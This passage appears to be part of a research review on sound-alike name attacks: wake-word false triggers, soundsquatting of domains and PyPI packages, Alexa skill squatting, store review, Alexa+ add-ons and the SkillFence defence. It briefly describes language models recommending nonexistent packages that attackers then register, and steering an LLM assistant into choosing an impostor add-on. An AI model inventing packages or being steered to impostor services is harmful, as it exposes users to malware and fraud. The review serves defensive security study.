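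In *GraphemeAug*, Harry Zhang, Partridge and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a program to generate sound-alikes for "Hey Google" by inserting, deleting or replacing letters. The program swaps vowels only for vowels and consonants only for consonants. One edit can give "Hey Poogle", and three can give "Hevy Gologlu". They edited letters instead of phonemes so that the results would not depend on software that predicts pronunciations.

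The researchers started from real recordings of requests such as "Hey Indy, what's the weather?" A speech synthesiser imitated each speaker's voice and rhythm, but replaced "Hey Indy" with "Hey Google" for a positive example or left it out for a negative one. With added noise and echoes, this produced 195 million examples of each kind. In the new versions, sound-alikes replaced 10% of the negatives. The detector had only about 320,000 parameters.

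The table gives the detector's AUC, which is the probability, in percent, that it scores a random recording of a real person saying "Hey Google" above a random negative recording.

| Sound-alikes in training | Against ordinary speech | Against synthetic sound-alikes (three edits) | Against sound-alikes spoken by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| Hand-picked English phrases | 99.57 | 91.7 | 99.0 |
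| Generated, one edit | 99.61 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Generated, three edits | 99.63 | 98.8 | 98.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a 61% improvement, which is the relative drop in the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.1% to 1.2% in the middle column.

The last column is more impressive because the detector trained on 433 one-edit variants did just as well as the one trained on hand-picked phrases, whose training data had included that test's phrases in synthetic voices. On invented sound-alikes, training on hand-picked phrases made the detector worse than training on no sound-alikes at all. Variety mattered more than the number of edits, and 10,000 different sound-alikes worked much better than ten.

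Some edits change the spelling without changing the sound, so the detector may learn to reject a correct "Hey Google". The researchers warn of this risk when only a few edits are made, though the scores against ordinary speech barely fell. The AUC averages over all thresholds, while a product uses one, so these figures can't be converted into false wake-ups per hour.

In *LLM-Synth4KWS*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose words for training a wake-word detector. Users pick their own wake word, so nobody can prepare sound-alikes for it in advance. The researchers asked the model for 100 simple words containing each of 20 English vowels, had a synthesiser say each word 100 times in varied voices, and trained the detector to tell apart words with the same vowel. Their measure of errors among such words fell by 11.3%.

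The new detector did worse than the old one in two cases. In the group that included "three" and "tree", errors rose by almost 10%, possibly because the synthesiser pronounced the two words nearly identically and the training still forced the detector to separate them. The new detector also missed slightly more real keywords when the researchers set the threshold high enough to keep false acceptances below 1%, as a device that listens all day requires.

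*CORD-KWS* (2026) uses the nearest words by phoneme edit distance as extra negative examples, and *MALEFA* (2026) trains its detector to compare individual phonemes and penalises false alarms directly. *Normalise or condition?* (2026), a study of voice commands for drones, found that detectors could not reject kinds of sound missing from their negative examples. Adding background sounds and overlapping words cut one detector's false triggers on nearby speech from 119 to 51 an hour, still far too many. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) instead looks for false wake-ups after the recogniser has transcribed the speech.

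### Why skill names are harder to protect

Searching for confusable phrases works in much the same way for wake words and invocation names. A skill store could follow Schönherr and colleagues in taking the weights from a recogniser and penalising added and missing sounds separately, but it would have to check both against errors on skill names.

Unlike name squatting, a false wake-up needs no registered rival, so any phrase in the language can cause one, and the recording goes to the assistant's provider. An attacker gains only by also controlling what the device hears next. In a 2015 attack that Schönherr and colleagues describe, "cocaine noodles" woke Google's assistant on a phone, and the attacker could then play a command to send a text or open a website. A squatting name works only once someone has registered it and the assistant selects it, but the victim then supplies the requests,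 so the attacker doesn't have to play any.

Negative training also suits wake words much better than skill names. The manufacturer knows the wake word in advance and can treat every other phrase as wrong. In a skill store, the sound-alike may be the name of a legitimate skill. If Amazon trained Alexa to reject "fish geek" to protect "Phish Geek", people who wanted facts about fish could no longer open their skill. Since the two names sound identical, the training would also block requests for "Phish Geek".

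## Generating sound-alike domain names

People were registering sound-alike web addresses before smart speakers had skill stores. The victim is usually a person who hears an address and types the wrong spelling. This listener, rather than a speech recogniser, turns the speech into text, and the browser looks up exactly what they typed.

Nikiforakis, Balduzzi and colleagues (2014) named the practice in *Soundsquatting* and explained how it differs from typosquatting. Someone who types "whetherportal" instead of "weatherportal" has typed what they meant to, but chosen the wrong word. Sometimes both spellings are valid, and a listener who hears about a bank called "Guaranty" can't tell by ear that its name isn't spelled "Guarantee".

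### Swapping words for homophones

The researchers built a program called AutoSS around a table of 2,913 words in 1,337 sets of homophones. They took most of the sets from a website about homophones and from Wikipedia, then added numbers, such as "9" for "nine", and internet slang, such as "u" for "you".

Domain names have no spaces, so AutoSS first has to find the words in them. It searches each name for every word in a dictionary, which also turns up accidental words. "Leaseweb", for example, contains "sew" as well as "lease" and "web". The program tries combinations of these words until one spells the whole name, which rules out "sew". It then replaces at most two words at a time with their homophones.

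AutoSS generated 8,476 new names from the domains of 9,926 popular websites. It found no homophones in 67.3% of the domains. It also treated names in other languages as English, finding the word "do" in the name of the French retailer La Redoute. The researchers checked 424 of the generated names by hand and rejected 80 (19%) as implausible.

Somebody had already registered 1,823 of the names (21.5%). The researchers visited each one to see what its owner was doing with it:

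| Use | Domains |
|---|---|
| Showing advertisements or offering the name for sale | 954 |
| Offline, showing an error or under construction | 331 |
| Legitimate use by another organisation | 300 |
| Owned by the target, usually to redirect visitors | 155 |
| Collecting commission for "referring" visitors to the target | 32 |
| Diverting visitors to another business | 22 |
| Scams, such as fake lotteries and surveys | 16 |
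| Promoting someone or something related to the target | 7 |
| Malware, phishing or collecting private information | 6 |

The paper classifies 1,037 of these domains (57%) as malicious, but 954 of those only showed advertisements or were for sale. The six in the last row are the clearest cases of serious harm.

To find out whether people make these mistakes, Nikiforakis and colleagues registered 30 unused names. Together the names received an average of 1,718 requests a month that seemed to come from people, or 57 per name. The researchers removed requests from known bots, but bots that hide their identity may have remained in the count. Six names received more than half of the requests. The busiest name replaced "the" with "thee", so it could also have attracted people who accidentally pressed a key twice.

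The content of the traffic is better evidence. The researchers received emails meant for users of the genuine sites, including phone bills and login details. They also registered "jimdoe", which sounds like the website-building service Jimdo, and visitors tried to reach 176 personal sites there that existed on the real service. These people clearly wanted the genuine service, though nobody knows whether they had heard its name or only misremembered it.

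Speech synthesis creates a related risk for people who can't see a link. The researchers had six programs read out "youtube" and "yewtube", and the two sounded identical in all six. They suggest such programs spell out links letter by letter.

### Writing new spellings for a sound

A homophone table can only swap one listed word for another. In *Sound-skwatter*, Valentim, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to spell any sequence of sounds. This reverses the spelling-to-sound conversion that store scanners use. Speech synthesis software first turns the target name into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has symbols for the sounds of all languages. The network then writes a spelling one letter at a time.

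Its probability for a whole spelling is a product, much like an end-to-end recogniser's probability for a transcript:

P(spelling | sound) = P(letter 1 | sound) × P(letter 2 | letter 1, sound) × … × P(stop | all letters, sound)

Suppose the target is "by", and the network gives B a probability of 0.99 as the first letter. Suppose it then gives Y 0.6 and U 0.3. After "by" it stops with probability 0.7 or adds an E with probability 0.3, and after "bu" it always adds a Y. If it always stops after three letters, these invented numbers give:

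| Spelling | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| by | 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 |
| buy | 0.99 × 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |
| bye | 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |

Sound-skwatter uses beam search, which follows several partial spellings at once, whereas a program that always took the most likely letter would produce only "by". It extends each partial spelling with its two most likely next letters, keeps the 64 most probable results and repeats. The output is a ranked list, so a brand's owner can start with the most likely names.

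The network learned from a spell checker's list of 125,929 American English words. During training, it also had to reconstruct each word's spectrogram, a picture of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. The researchers added this task to teach the network which sounds are similar, but it made little difference. Sound-skwatter found 83.9% of the known homophones with the task and 81.8% without it. In a later test on 766 spellings, the version trained with spectrograms missed 67 and the version trained without them missed 65, according to Valentim's doctoral thesis, *Generative Approaches to Sound-Squatting* (2024).

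The 83.9% may also be somewhat inflated, because the homophones came from the same word list as the training data. The network had already seen most of the spellings it had to find.

### Hearing in one language and writing in another

A French speaker who hears the English word "ash" may write the French word "hache" ("axe"), which sounds the same. Vieira Valentim, Drago and colleagues (2024) extended the method to such cases in *X-squatter*. Their program takes a target name, a "read language" for pronouncing it, and a "write language" for spelling what a listener hears. They trained it on British and American English, French and Brazilian Portuguese.

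Sound-alike spellings are hard to generate for foreign words because languages have different sounds. The Italian pronunciation of "gnocchi" begins with a consonant that English lacks, so a network that treats each phonetic symbol as a separate item has no basis for predicting what an English speaker would write. An earlier version of the program suggested "nowey" and "norie" for it.

X-squatter replaces each symbol with a list of 21 features that describe how a speaker produces the sound. An unfamiliar sound shares most of its features with some familiar one, so the network can spell it similarly.

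Valentim tested X-squatter and a version without features on 30 Italian words containing sounds that were missing from the training languages. He measured how far the pronunciation of each suggested spelling was from the original, on a scale where "think" and "sink" are 7.25 apart. The average distance was 9.3 for X-squatter and 13.8 for the version without features. For words with only familiar sounds, X-squatter did slightly worse, at 8.1 against 7.6. The scale may favour X-squatter because both use the same set of features.

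### How many of the names exist

The three programs' results look easy to compare, but the researchers counted in different ways:

| | AutoSS | Sound-skwatter | X-squatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target names | 9,926 | 164 | 10,000 |
| Names generated | 8,476 | 3,681 | 545,509 |
| Names per target | 0.9 | 22 | 55 |
| Where the researchers looked | Under the target's own ending | Under ten endings, such as .com and .org | Under any ending |
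| Found | 1,823 of 8,476 (21.5%) | 3,692 of 36,810 (10.0%) | 84,377 of 545,509 (15.5%) |

In Sound-skwatter's percentage, each combination of a name and a domain ending counts separately. In X-squatter's, a name counts once if it appeared under any of 5,155 endings in public logs of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. AutoSS has the highest percentage, but its names consist of real words, which people often register for unrelated reasons.

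The clearest advantage of the neural generators is that they work for more targets. AutoSS found nothing to swap in two thirds of its targets, whereas X-squatter produced at least one existing name for 9,586 of its 10,000 targets.

Vieira Valentim and colleagues also ran a tool that combines typing errors, look-alike characters and a homophone list. Only 7.7% of its 7.9 million names existed, half of X-squatter's share. Much of the difference comes from 52,089 names that both tools produced, 62% of which existed. Without these, 10.5% of X-squatter's names existed, compared with 7.4% of the other tool's.

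Most of the existing names showed no sign of an attack. When the researchers visited 1,038 domains that X-squatter had generated from 12 brands with a history of phishing, 463 showed only errors, 279 were legitimate sites and seven were probably part of phishing campaigns. At least one security company had flagged 237 (6%) of Sound-skwatter's 3,692 domains as malicious.

### Names of software packages

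Programmers often install software by typing a package's name, which they may have heard from a colleague or teacher. Vieira Valentim and colleagues generated 518,180 sound-alikes for the names of 5,000 popular packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Over 967 days, 1,579 of the generated names existed on PyPI at some point, or 3.0 per thousand, compared with 2.2 per thousand for names generated by the other tool.

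X-squatter's whole advantage here comes from the names that both programs produced. Without them, its rate falls to 1.1 per thousand and the other tool's to 2.1. A name that only sounds like a popular package is therefore less likely to exist than one that resembles it in some other way. Many of the sound-alikes also seemed harmless, such as "Noompy", a homage to the widely used package "numpy".

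Newer work on packages covers confusable names more generally. *ConfuGuard* (2025) uses package metadata to detect attacks, and *AgentGuard* (2026) combines metadata with package contents. This information could help distinguish an attack from a homage, which comparing sounds can't do.

A newer kind of squatting exploits mistakes by language models. When they write code, they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register those names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested recent models with 39,969 prompts. Even the model that did this least recommended nonexistent packages 1,098 times, under 605 different names. People had registered some of the invented names, at least one of them for malware. The attack resembles skill squatting because the attacker registers a name that software produces by mistake, though these errors don't involve sound.

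### Invented brand names

Many brand names are not made of dictionary words, so a homophone table can't be used to respell them. Kumar and colleagues' phoneme error model had a similar limit, since it discarded every result that wasn't an English word. A generator that writes letter by letter can respell any name it has a pronunciation for. Sound-skwatter's suggestions included "netflics" and "kwora", which Netflix and Quora had already registered to protect themselves.

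The quality of the generated names depends on the accuracy of the source pronunciation. For English, the synthesis software supplies only one pronunciation per name, so if people pronounce a brand in two ways, the method suggests sound-alikes for only one of them.

A skill store can compare new names directly with existing ones, so it doesn't need a generator. Generators are more useful to a brand's owner, who wants to know which names to watch for before anybody registers them.

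### Tests on listeners but not on recognisers

None of these studies tested the generated names on a speech recogniser. Valentim and colleagues left speech-to-text systems for future work, and the X-squatter paper does the same for smart speakers.

In the closest test, Valentim played 20 domain names in a synthetic British voice to 32 people, none of them native English speakers, and asked them to write down what they heard. Nobody got all 20 right, and he counted 219 different wrong versions. Nobody understood the ending ".ru", and one listener wrote "centrinvest.ru" as "centrinvesthrough".

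He then checked which programs had predicted these mistakes. His four generators produced 8,614 candidates, and five existing tools produced 137,144. In general, a larger share of his generators' candidates than of the existing tools' matched something a listener had written. This supports using his generators to protect web addresses, at least for listeners like these.

The result may not carry over to skill names, because recognisers strongly favour familiar words. Only 1,975 of the 47,024 spellings in Sound-skwatter's homophone test were dictionary words. A person who is unsure how to spell "community" might write "kommunity", one of the program's suggestions, but a recogniser trained on ordinary text would hardly ever produce that spelling. There are exceptions, such as Alexa's "Xcelerate". An attacker can find these without a generator by playing the target name to the assistant, as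 Nan Zhang and colleagues did.

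## Store review of skill names and the move to language-model assistants

Amazon reviews every skill before publishing it, so it can reject a squatting name before any user can say it. Comparing spellings finds exact copies, but the store has to compare phonemes to catch a pair such as "phish geek" and "fish geek".

In a trademark check, a reviewer needs documents proving that the developer may use a brand. The check can protect a company's name, but not an ordinary description that nobody owns, such as "sleep sounds".

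Amazon could also play its own recogniser recordings of people asking for established skills and check whether any of the requests opened the new skill. This would be more reliable than measuring phoneme distance, which is 0 both for "sell" and "cell", where squatting worked, and for "boil" and "Boyle", where it failed.

### The naming rules

Amazon introduced many of its present rules for invocation names in May 2016. A name may not infringe a trademark, and it may be a single word only if that word is the developer's own brand. It may not contain a wake word, a word used to start skills (such as "open"), or the words "skill" or "app". It must also be "phonetically distinct", so that Alexa doesn't mistake it for a similar name.

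Hooda and colleagues write that Amazon's guidelines prohibit duplicate names, but the English list that Amazon updated in March 2024 contains no such rule.

Amazon seems to have written the rules mainly to make skills easy to open, and they block squatters only in some cases. Of the four words that Zhang and colleagues added to target names, the rules exclude only "app". They forbid "the" in two-word names, so they don't exclude a three-word name like "the sleep sounds". They don't mention "please" or "my".

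By 2024, Amazon also wanted documents proving ownership of a one-word brand name and warned that it might reject names that were too generic. Another new rule stops developers from spelling out the sound of initials, such as "ay double u ess" for "a. w. s.", which would exclude one kind of squatting name. In the American store, Lentzsch and colleagues found "i. p. lookup" and "eye pee lookup", two skills from different developers that did the same job.

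Amazon leaves much of the testing to developers. In 2021, it told them to check for homophones, such as "knight" and "night", before submitting a skill, and said that its testers would send advice on avoiding overlaps. Its current guide, dated October 2025, adds that made-up words are unlikely to work well because they are unfamiliar. A squatter's skill could pass such tests even if it also opened for people who wanted a different skill.

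Google was stricter. It banned duplicate names and, as Hooda and colleagues report, manually checked for names too close to existing ones, though it still accepted "walk log" alongside "work log".

### What reviewers missed

Lentzsch and colleagues tested whether they could publish skills while posing as well-known companies. They opened developer accounts under the names "Microsoft", "Samsung", "Ring" and "Withings", and Amazon published their skills. It blocked only "Philips", which it flagged as a possible trademark infringement. The researchers concluded that different employees were checking the names by hand, with inconsistent results. On the reviews page for the fake "Ring" skill, the developer's name linked to the real company's products.

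These were developer names, not invocation names, but if two skills have names that sound the same, the developer's name is one of the few things on the store page that could show a user which skill is genuine.

Hooda and colleagues tested a sound-alike by building a skill called PhitBit, whose invocation name, "phit bit", sounds like the fitness service Fitbit. Amazon's reviewers stopped them from copying Fitbit's graphics but did not object when the researchers gave Fitbit's web addresses for the developer's site, the privacy policy and account linking, the step in which users log in to connect an account.

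The researchers had to submit PhitBit several times. In one round, the reviewers said the skill didn't work, because their request had opened the genuine Fitbit skill. In a later round the request opened PhitBit, and Amazon eventually certified it. The researchers had chosen not to publish the skill after certification, so no customer could open it. They reported the problem to Amazon.

The failed test showed the reviewers that Alexa confused the two names, but they apparently saw this as a fault in the new skill. Reviewers checking for squatting would have seen a reason to reject the name.

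PhitBit and the two sound-alikes that Zhang and colleagues published show that such names could pass review, but not how often, because Amazon doesn't report how many names it rejects.

### Looking for squatters in the American store

Lentzsch and colleagues also looked for squatting by other developers, using the skills they had collected in January 2020. They converted the invocation names to three phonetic codes, including Soundex and Metaphone, and averaged the similarity scores. This gave 338 pairs with a score of at least 0.96 out of 1. The researchers then removed pairs that sounded clearly different to them, which left 85:

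| Difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophone or near-homophone | 32 | hear motivation / here motivation |
| Spelling | 29 | recipe organizer / recipe organiser |
| Punctuation | 18 | farmer's market / farmers market |
| Spacing | 6 | under water sounds / underwater sounds |

Researchers found no developer systematically registering names that resembled other people's. Some developers had registered sound-alike names for their own skills. One had registered both "Sat Sri Akaal" and "Sat Shri Akaal", probably so that Alexa would find the skill whichever spelling it transcribed.

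Developers can also repeat a name exactly. *SkillVet* counted 968 skills, across eight national stores, that had the same invocation name and developer as another skill in the same store. One developer had six skills called "Africa Facts" in the British store. The repetition may be an attempt to make Alexa more likely to choose one of the developer's skills over a rival's, and it doesn't require a recognition error.

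The search by Lentzsch and colleagues is good evidence that nobody was squatting on a large scale in early 2020, but weaker evidence that there were no squatters at all. They excluded the pair "github stats" and "github status" because people can hear the difference, but a recogniser might still confuse them. They also judged skills mainly by their names and store pages, and a skill can look harmless until its developer changes the code on the server. They add that Amazon may already have acted on earlier research, in which case any squatters could have been gone before the search.

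### Should a store ban similar names?

A strict ban on shared invocation names would affect many honest developers. Hooda and colleagues found 8,978 Alexa skills that shared an invocation name with at least one other skill, and Amazon would have to decide which of them could stay. *SkillVet* counted 171 uses of "cat facts" in the five English-language stores. The name is popular because it tells users what they will get. A ban on sound-alikes would also remove skills such as "recipe organiser", whose name differs from another skill's only in its British spelling.

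A ban could also reward whoever registers a name first. Hooda and colleagues warn that someone could take Fitbit's name before the company did and demand a large sum for it. They report that something similar happened on Google's platform, where outsiders took names that overlapped with those of popular services, which kept the services from using them. *SkillVet* mentions a company that offered "voice domain registration", so at least one business already treated spoken names like web addresses.

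The ransom problem comes from giving a name to the first person who asks. A store can avoid it by giving established services priority, as Amazon does when it reserves one-word brand names for their owners. This is harder for descriptive names. A store could protect the skill that most people already use, but that would help popular skills keep out new competitors.

A store could limit the number of names that need close attention by matching its review to the harm a mix-up could do. It could accept similar names for trivia skills, because a user loses only a few seconds if Alexa opens the wrong skill for cat facts. When a new name sounds like that of a skill that handles payments, accounts or locks, the store could require voice tests and proof of identity, since a user who reaches an impostor of a bank's skill could lose money.

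Store reviewers might be able to check even every sound-alike. In the 2017 scan, 13% of Alexa skills had a name within one phoneme change of another skill's differently spelled name. Reviewers would have needed to check only the later skill in each pair when it was submitted, so fewer than 13% of published skills would have needed a check.

Alexa could instead ask users which skill they meant. According to Lentzsch and colleagues, it already offered a list of likely skills when a request matched no name. Hooda and colleagues object that such questions defeat the purpose of opening skills automatically, though Alexa could remember each answer and ask only once.

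Alexa also can't settle the matter by asking "Do you want Phish Geek or Fish Geek?", because the two names sound the same. It would have to ask whether the user wanted the skill about the band or the one about the animal. That works when both developers are honest, but an impostor could copy the target's description as well as the sound of its name. For the question to help, Amazon would first have to verify who made each skill.

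### Can users tell which skill is talking?

A mistake in review would matter less if users could easily recognise an impostor. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang et al., 2019) surveyed 237 people, about half of whom owned an Alexa device. At the start of the survey, 62% believed Amazon programmed everything Alexa says.

The researchers then explained that other companies also make skills, and showed videos of someone using Alexa. After each video, participants said whether the skill came from Amazon or an outside developer. For the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 80% correctly chose an outside developer. Only 33% did so for a skill that gave baseball scores. The researchers had also built a skill that only appeared to change Alexa's parental controls, and just 3% realised that it wasn't Amazon's.

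Participants also heard a false system message, played by another of the researchers' own skills, that told them to hold down a button to reconnect to Wi-Fi. Doing so would have reset the device. 89% of participants thought the message was real, and some said they had heard it before, which was impossible.

Experience with Alexa didn't seem to help. Among people who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day, only 22% correctly identified the baseball skill. But this group had only 41 people, all from Mechanical Turk, while the full sample also included university students, so the difference may have other causes.

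People in the study had to distinguish Amazon from everyone else, not a target skill from a squatting skill. Zhang and colleagues' trial with sleep sounds is closer to the second task. Many users in that trial seem to have noticed the substitution, but a real attacker would copy the target's greeting to avoid being noticed.

*Jeopardy!* may have been easier to identify because users heard the host's voice instead of Alexa's. Major and colleagues suggest that Alexa could use a different voice, a chime or a coloured light for third-party skills. They acknowledge that users may not look at a speaker in the corner of a room, and that users already had 12 light patterns to learn.

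Such signals would expose a skill that pretends to be Alexa itself, but not a squatting skill, because the genuine target is usually an outside skill too and would have the same voice or light. The researchers also suggest that Alexa could announce the developer's name before a skill runs for the first time, which would work better against squatting. But if an attacker had registered as "Ring", Alexa would announce "Ring", so this also depends on Amazon checking who its developers are.

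### Alexa+ and the older skills

Google closed its platform for third-party voice actions in 2023, so the earlier results for Google Assistant describe a service that no longer exists.

Amazon announced Alexa+, an assistant built on large language models, in February 2025. *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025) presented three new sets of tools for connecting outside services to it. Amazon wanted to move away from requests such as "Alexa, ask [skill name] to", a pattern that *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (All Things Distributed, 2025) calls "familiar but unnatural".

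The fate of the older skills is less clear. An Amazon spokesperson told Lowpass, a technology newsletter, that Alexa+ would support "the vast majority" of the skills that customers use. But during the early rollout Aiir, which makes skills for radio stations, reported on its support page *Skills on Alexa+* that existing skills didn't appear to work on devices with Alexa+.

Some older skills do work, but their names can still cause trouble. My Media's *Alexa+ Certified (Jan 2026)* (2026), a support page for a music skill, recommends saying "ask My Media skill" when the short name conflicts with other services. A squatter could not easily exploit that phrase, because Amazon doesn't allow the word "skill" in an invocation name.

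### Do spoken names still decide?

Amazon calls the new services "add-ons", and some of them don't need a spoken name. In an example from Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons*, a user asks for Thai restaurants that deliver, and Alexa+ looks for add-ons that can handle the request and passes it on. Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* also describes "Natural Discovery", in which Alexa+ suggests a service that suits the situation, with "no name recognition required".

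A sound-alike name gives an attacker no advantage when the user makes a request without naming an add-on, because there is no name for the recogniser to get wrong. The attacker would instead have to get the language model to select their add-on as the best one for the job.

Other add-ons still depend on names. Developers can connect a service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to use outside tools. Amazon says that, by default, customers start an MCP add-on by name, either by saying "open" and the name or by including the name in a longer request, such as one to book a hotel in Portland. Amazon's *Design Guide*, updated in July 2026, tells developers to choose a name that is short, distinct and easy to pronounce.

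The longer form of request, which includes a task as well as a skill's name, gives Alexa+ more information for choosing the right skill. If the recogniser mistakes a hotel service's name for a trivia game's, the task shows that the game is wrong. The task doesn't help if the impostor also claims to book hotels, and a request with only "open" and a name doesn't include one.

Amazon says that Alexa+ asks the customer to choose when several add-ons can fulfil a request. This resembles the confirmation question, but it may not protect against a squatter. If the recogniser transcribes the squatting name and Alexa+ searches only for that spelling, it will find one match and would not ask. Amazon does not say in its description whether Alexa+ also considers names that sound similar.

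Amazon has changed the rules for developers more clearly. The table compares the original skills with add-ons, using Amazon's *Policy Requirements* from July 2026 and its other guidance:

| | Original skills | Alexa+ add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | Anyone with a developer account whose skill passes review | Selected partners |
| Store name and spoken name | Can differ | Are the same |
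| Names already in use | Several skills can share one | Amazon rejects duplicate or near-duplicate submissions |
| Similar-sounding names | Must be "phonetically distinct" | Developers should choose a "distinct" name |
| Asking for private details aloud | Lentzsch and colleagues' skill asked for a phone number | Amazon prohibits it |

The policy on duplicates covers whole submissions, so an add-on with a similar-sounding name but different content might not break it. The list of requirements has no separate rule about names that sound alike.

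Amazon reviews some types of add-on more strictly than others. The developer name on a financial add-on must match the bank's, and a verified representative of the bank must authorise the add-on. A shopping add-on that links to customers' accounts needs an invocation name that matches the seller. Every add-on must show a permission prompt before its first use, explaining what data it will share. A user might notice an impostor at that point, much as phone users can when they install an app.

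These rules will work only if Amazon enforces them. The older rules already required phonetically distinct names, and PhitBit still passed. According to Amazon, an MCP add-on also relies on the developer's server, so a developer may still be able to change how a service behaves after review.

The limit on who can publish is probably the strongest protection for now, because a squatter would first have to become an Amazon partner. That protection would disappear if Amazon opened Alexa+ to all developers, as it did with the original Alexa in 2015.

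The squatting experiments by Kumar, Zhang, Lentzsch, Hooda and their colleagues all came before Alexa+, so their success rates can't be applied to it. A new test would need pairs of add-ons that have similar names and offer the same service. Researchers could compare requests that contain only a name with requests that also describe the task, and count how often Alexa+ opens the wrong add-on and how often it asks which one the user meant.

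## SkillFence, a defence based on what the user already uses

"Capital One" and "Capitol Won" sound identical, so no recogniser can tell from the sound alone which one a user means. But someone who often visits the bank's website, or has its app on their phone, probably wants the bank's skill. Hooda and colleagues used this idea to build SkillFence, a Chrome browser extension supported by a server. It decides in advance which of several similar-sounding skills Alexa should open, and requires no changes to Alexa.

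### From browsing history to the right skill

The server first finds the skills a user could confuse by building a graph in which each point is a skill and a line joins any two whose names sound close enough. It measures the distance between names using the same edit weights as Zhang and colleagues' store scanner and adjusts it for length. In Hooda and colleagues' graph of 51,964 skills, two skills are about 500 apart on average on their scale, and the cutoff for a line is 400.

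The server then has to establish which skill belongs to which company. An impostor can put a company's web addresses in its own store listing, as PhitBit did with Fitbit's, but it can't normally make the company's website link back to it. SkillFence therefore searches the websites named in each listing for a link to that skill's page on Amazon. If it finds one, it treats the website and the skill as having the same owner and records the website's certificate, which proves to a browser that it has reached the genuine site. The search skips pages where visitors can post, such as help forums, because an attacker could plant a link there.

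Every five minutes, the extension checks the user's browsing history and the Android apps in their Google account against the server's list of verified skills. An attacker could try to exploit this by setting up a website that links to a malicious skill and luring people to the site. To make that harder, SkillFence counts a website only if the user has visited it in several sessions and opened at least three of its pages each time. It also ignores visits that come straight after a visit to a skill's store page.

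Finally, the extension enables every skill that matches the user's history and disables that skill's neighbours in the graph. For someone who regularly visits Fitbit's website, it would enable the genuine Fitbit skill and disable a published skill called PhitBit. Alexa usually enables a skill automatically when a user asks for it, but Hooda and colleagues report that it won't open one that somebody has explicitly disabled. If a skill has no match in the user's history and no matched neighbour, SkillFence leaves it alone and Alexa chooses as usual.

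### Testing the switch

Amazon's research gives reason to expect that enabling a skill affects Alexa's choice. In *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to choose among 1,500 skills when a request did not name one. Its first choice was right 80.46% of the time. When the researchers also gave the network a list of the skills each user had enabled, this rose to 91.97%.

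Hooda and colleagues tested the effect on requests that do name a skill, starting with 28 skills in eight groups. The skills in each group shared an invocation name. They enabled each skill in turn, disabled the others in its group and asked for it by name. No request opened the wrong skill, but five of the 28 synthesised requests and seven of the 28 human ones opened nothing.

The second test used 53 skills with different but similar-sounding names, from an unusually crowded part of the store. The researchers paired skills whose names sounded close and asked for one skill in each pair, first with Alexa in its default state and then with the requested skill enabled and the other disabled. They made the human requests by joining clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Some names contained words missing from the recordings, so there were only 48 human requests, compared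 with 106 synthesised ones.

| Voice | State of the skills | Opened the target | Opened the wrong skill | Opened nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | Default | 62 | 30 | 14 |
| Synthesised | Target enabled, neighbour disabled | 96 | 0 | 10 |
| Human | Default | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| Human | Target enabled, neighbour disabled | 46 | 0 | 2 |

More than a quarter of the requests opened the wrong skill by default, so the drop to zero is a large effect. It doesn't prove that errors never happen, since a true error rate of almost 3% could still produce none in 106 independent requests. For the human results, the researchers tried each request with three speakers and recorded the majority result, so the table would not show a wrong opening that happened for only one of them. They also sent the audio directly to Alexa's online service, which avoided the noise and echoes of a real room.

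The researchers never tested enabling the target alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from disabling its neighbour. Disabling neighbours takes up most of the setup time and can block skills that the user wants. If enabling the target were enough, SkillFence could avoid both problems.

### How far apart is safe?

The researchers chose the cutoff of 400 by measuring the distance between the names in each of the 43 wrong openings. No pair was more than 400 apart, and most were much closer. All the squatting pairs they took from earlier studies were within 250.

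An attacker who knew the cutoff could register a name just beyond it. Hooda and colleagues reply that Alexa is less likely to confuse names that far apart. This held for the skills they tested, but those skills' developers had mostly chosen names for ordinary reasons. A squatter can instead play the target name to Alexa many times and look for a recurring error of any size, as Zhang and colleagues did. The cutoff makes such an error harder to find, but the experiment doesn't rule one out.

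### A trial with 116 people's records

To see how SkillFence would work for real users, Hooda and colleagues recruited 116 people through Mechanical Turk who owned an Alexa device and an Android phone. A temporary browser extension recorded the skills they had enabled, their apps and their visits to relevant websites. Participants then marked the skills they actually used, because people can enable a skill, try it once and forget it. The researchers added random skills to the list to catch people who ticked boxes without reading.

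The participants used 162 skills, but SkillFence's list lacked 72 of them because the researchers had found no link to them on the companies' websites. (Elsewhere the paper gives 72 as the number that did have links.) The researchers checked the missing skills by hand and added them. SkillFence would have protected fewer skills with only the links it found automatically, so the results show how it might perform if more companies linked to their skills.

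With the cutoff at 400, SkillFence disabled 9.17% of the skills that people needed. This can happen when SkillFence finds no evidence that someone uses a skill but finds evidence for another with a similar name. The paper's abstract says that SkillFence secures the other 90.83%, which overstates the result. The paper defines these as the skills that SkillFence did not disable, so they can include skills left in their default, unprotected state.

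SkillFence also failed to disable 19.83% of potential squatters, which the researchers defined as skills a person didn't use whose names were within a distance of 400 of one they did. This figure mainly reflects how often SkillFence failed to match a skill that someone used, because it disables everything within that distance of each skill it matches. It is not the success rate of an attack, since most of the potential squatters were presumably ordinary skills. A higher cutoff would have made both error rates equal, at 16.5%, so choosing 400 favoured convenience somewhat over security.

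The researchers then set up a test account for each participant and asked Alexa for every skill that person used. On average, SkillFence reduced the share of a person's requests that opened the wrong skill from 6.2% to 1.8%, and raised the share that opened the correct one from 68% to 86%. Across all participants, the number of requests that opened the wrong skill fell from 23 to six. Four of those six involved skills without a verifiable link, and the other two involved skills with no related website visits or apps in the participant's records.

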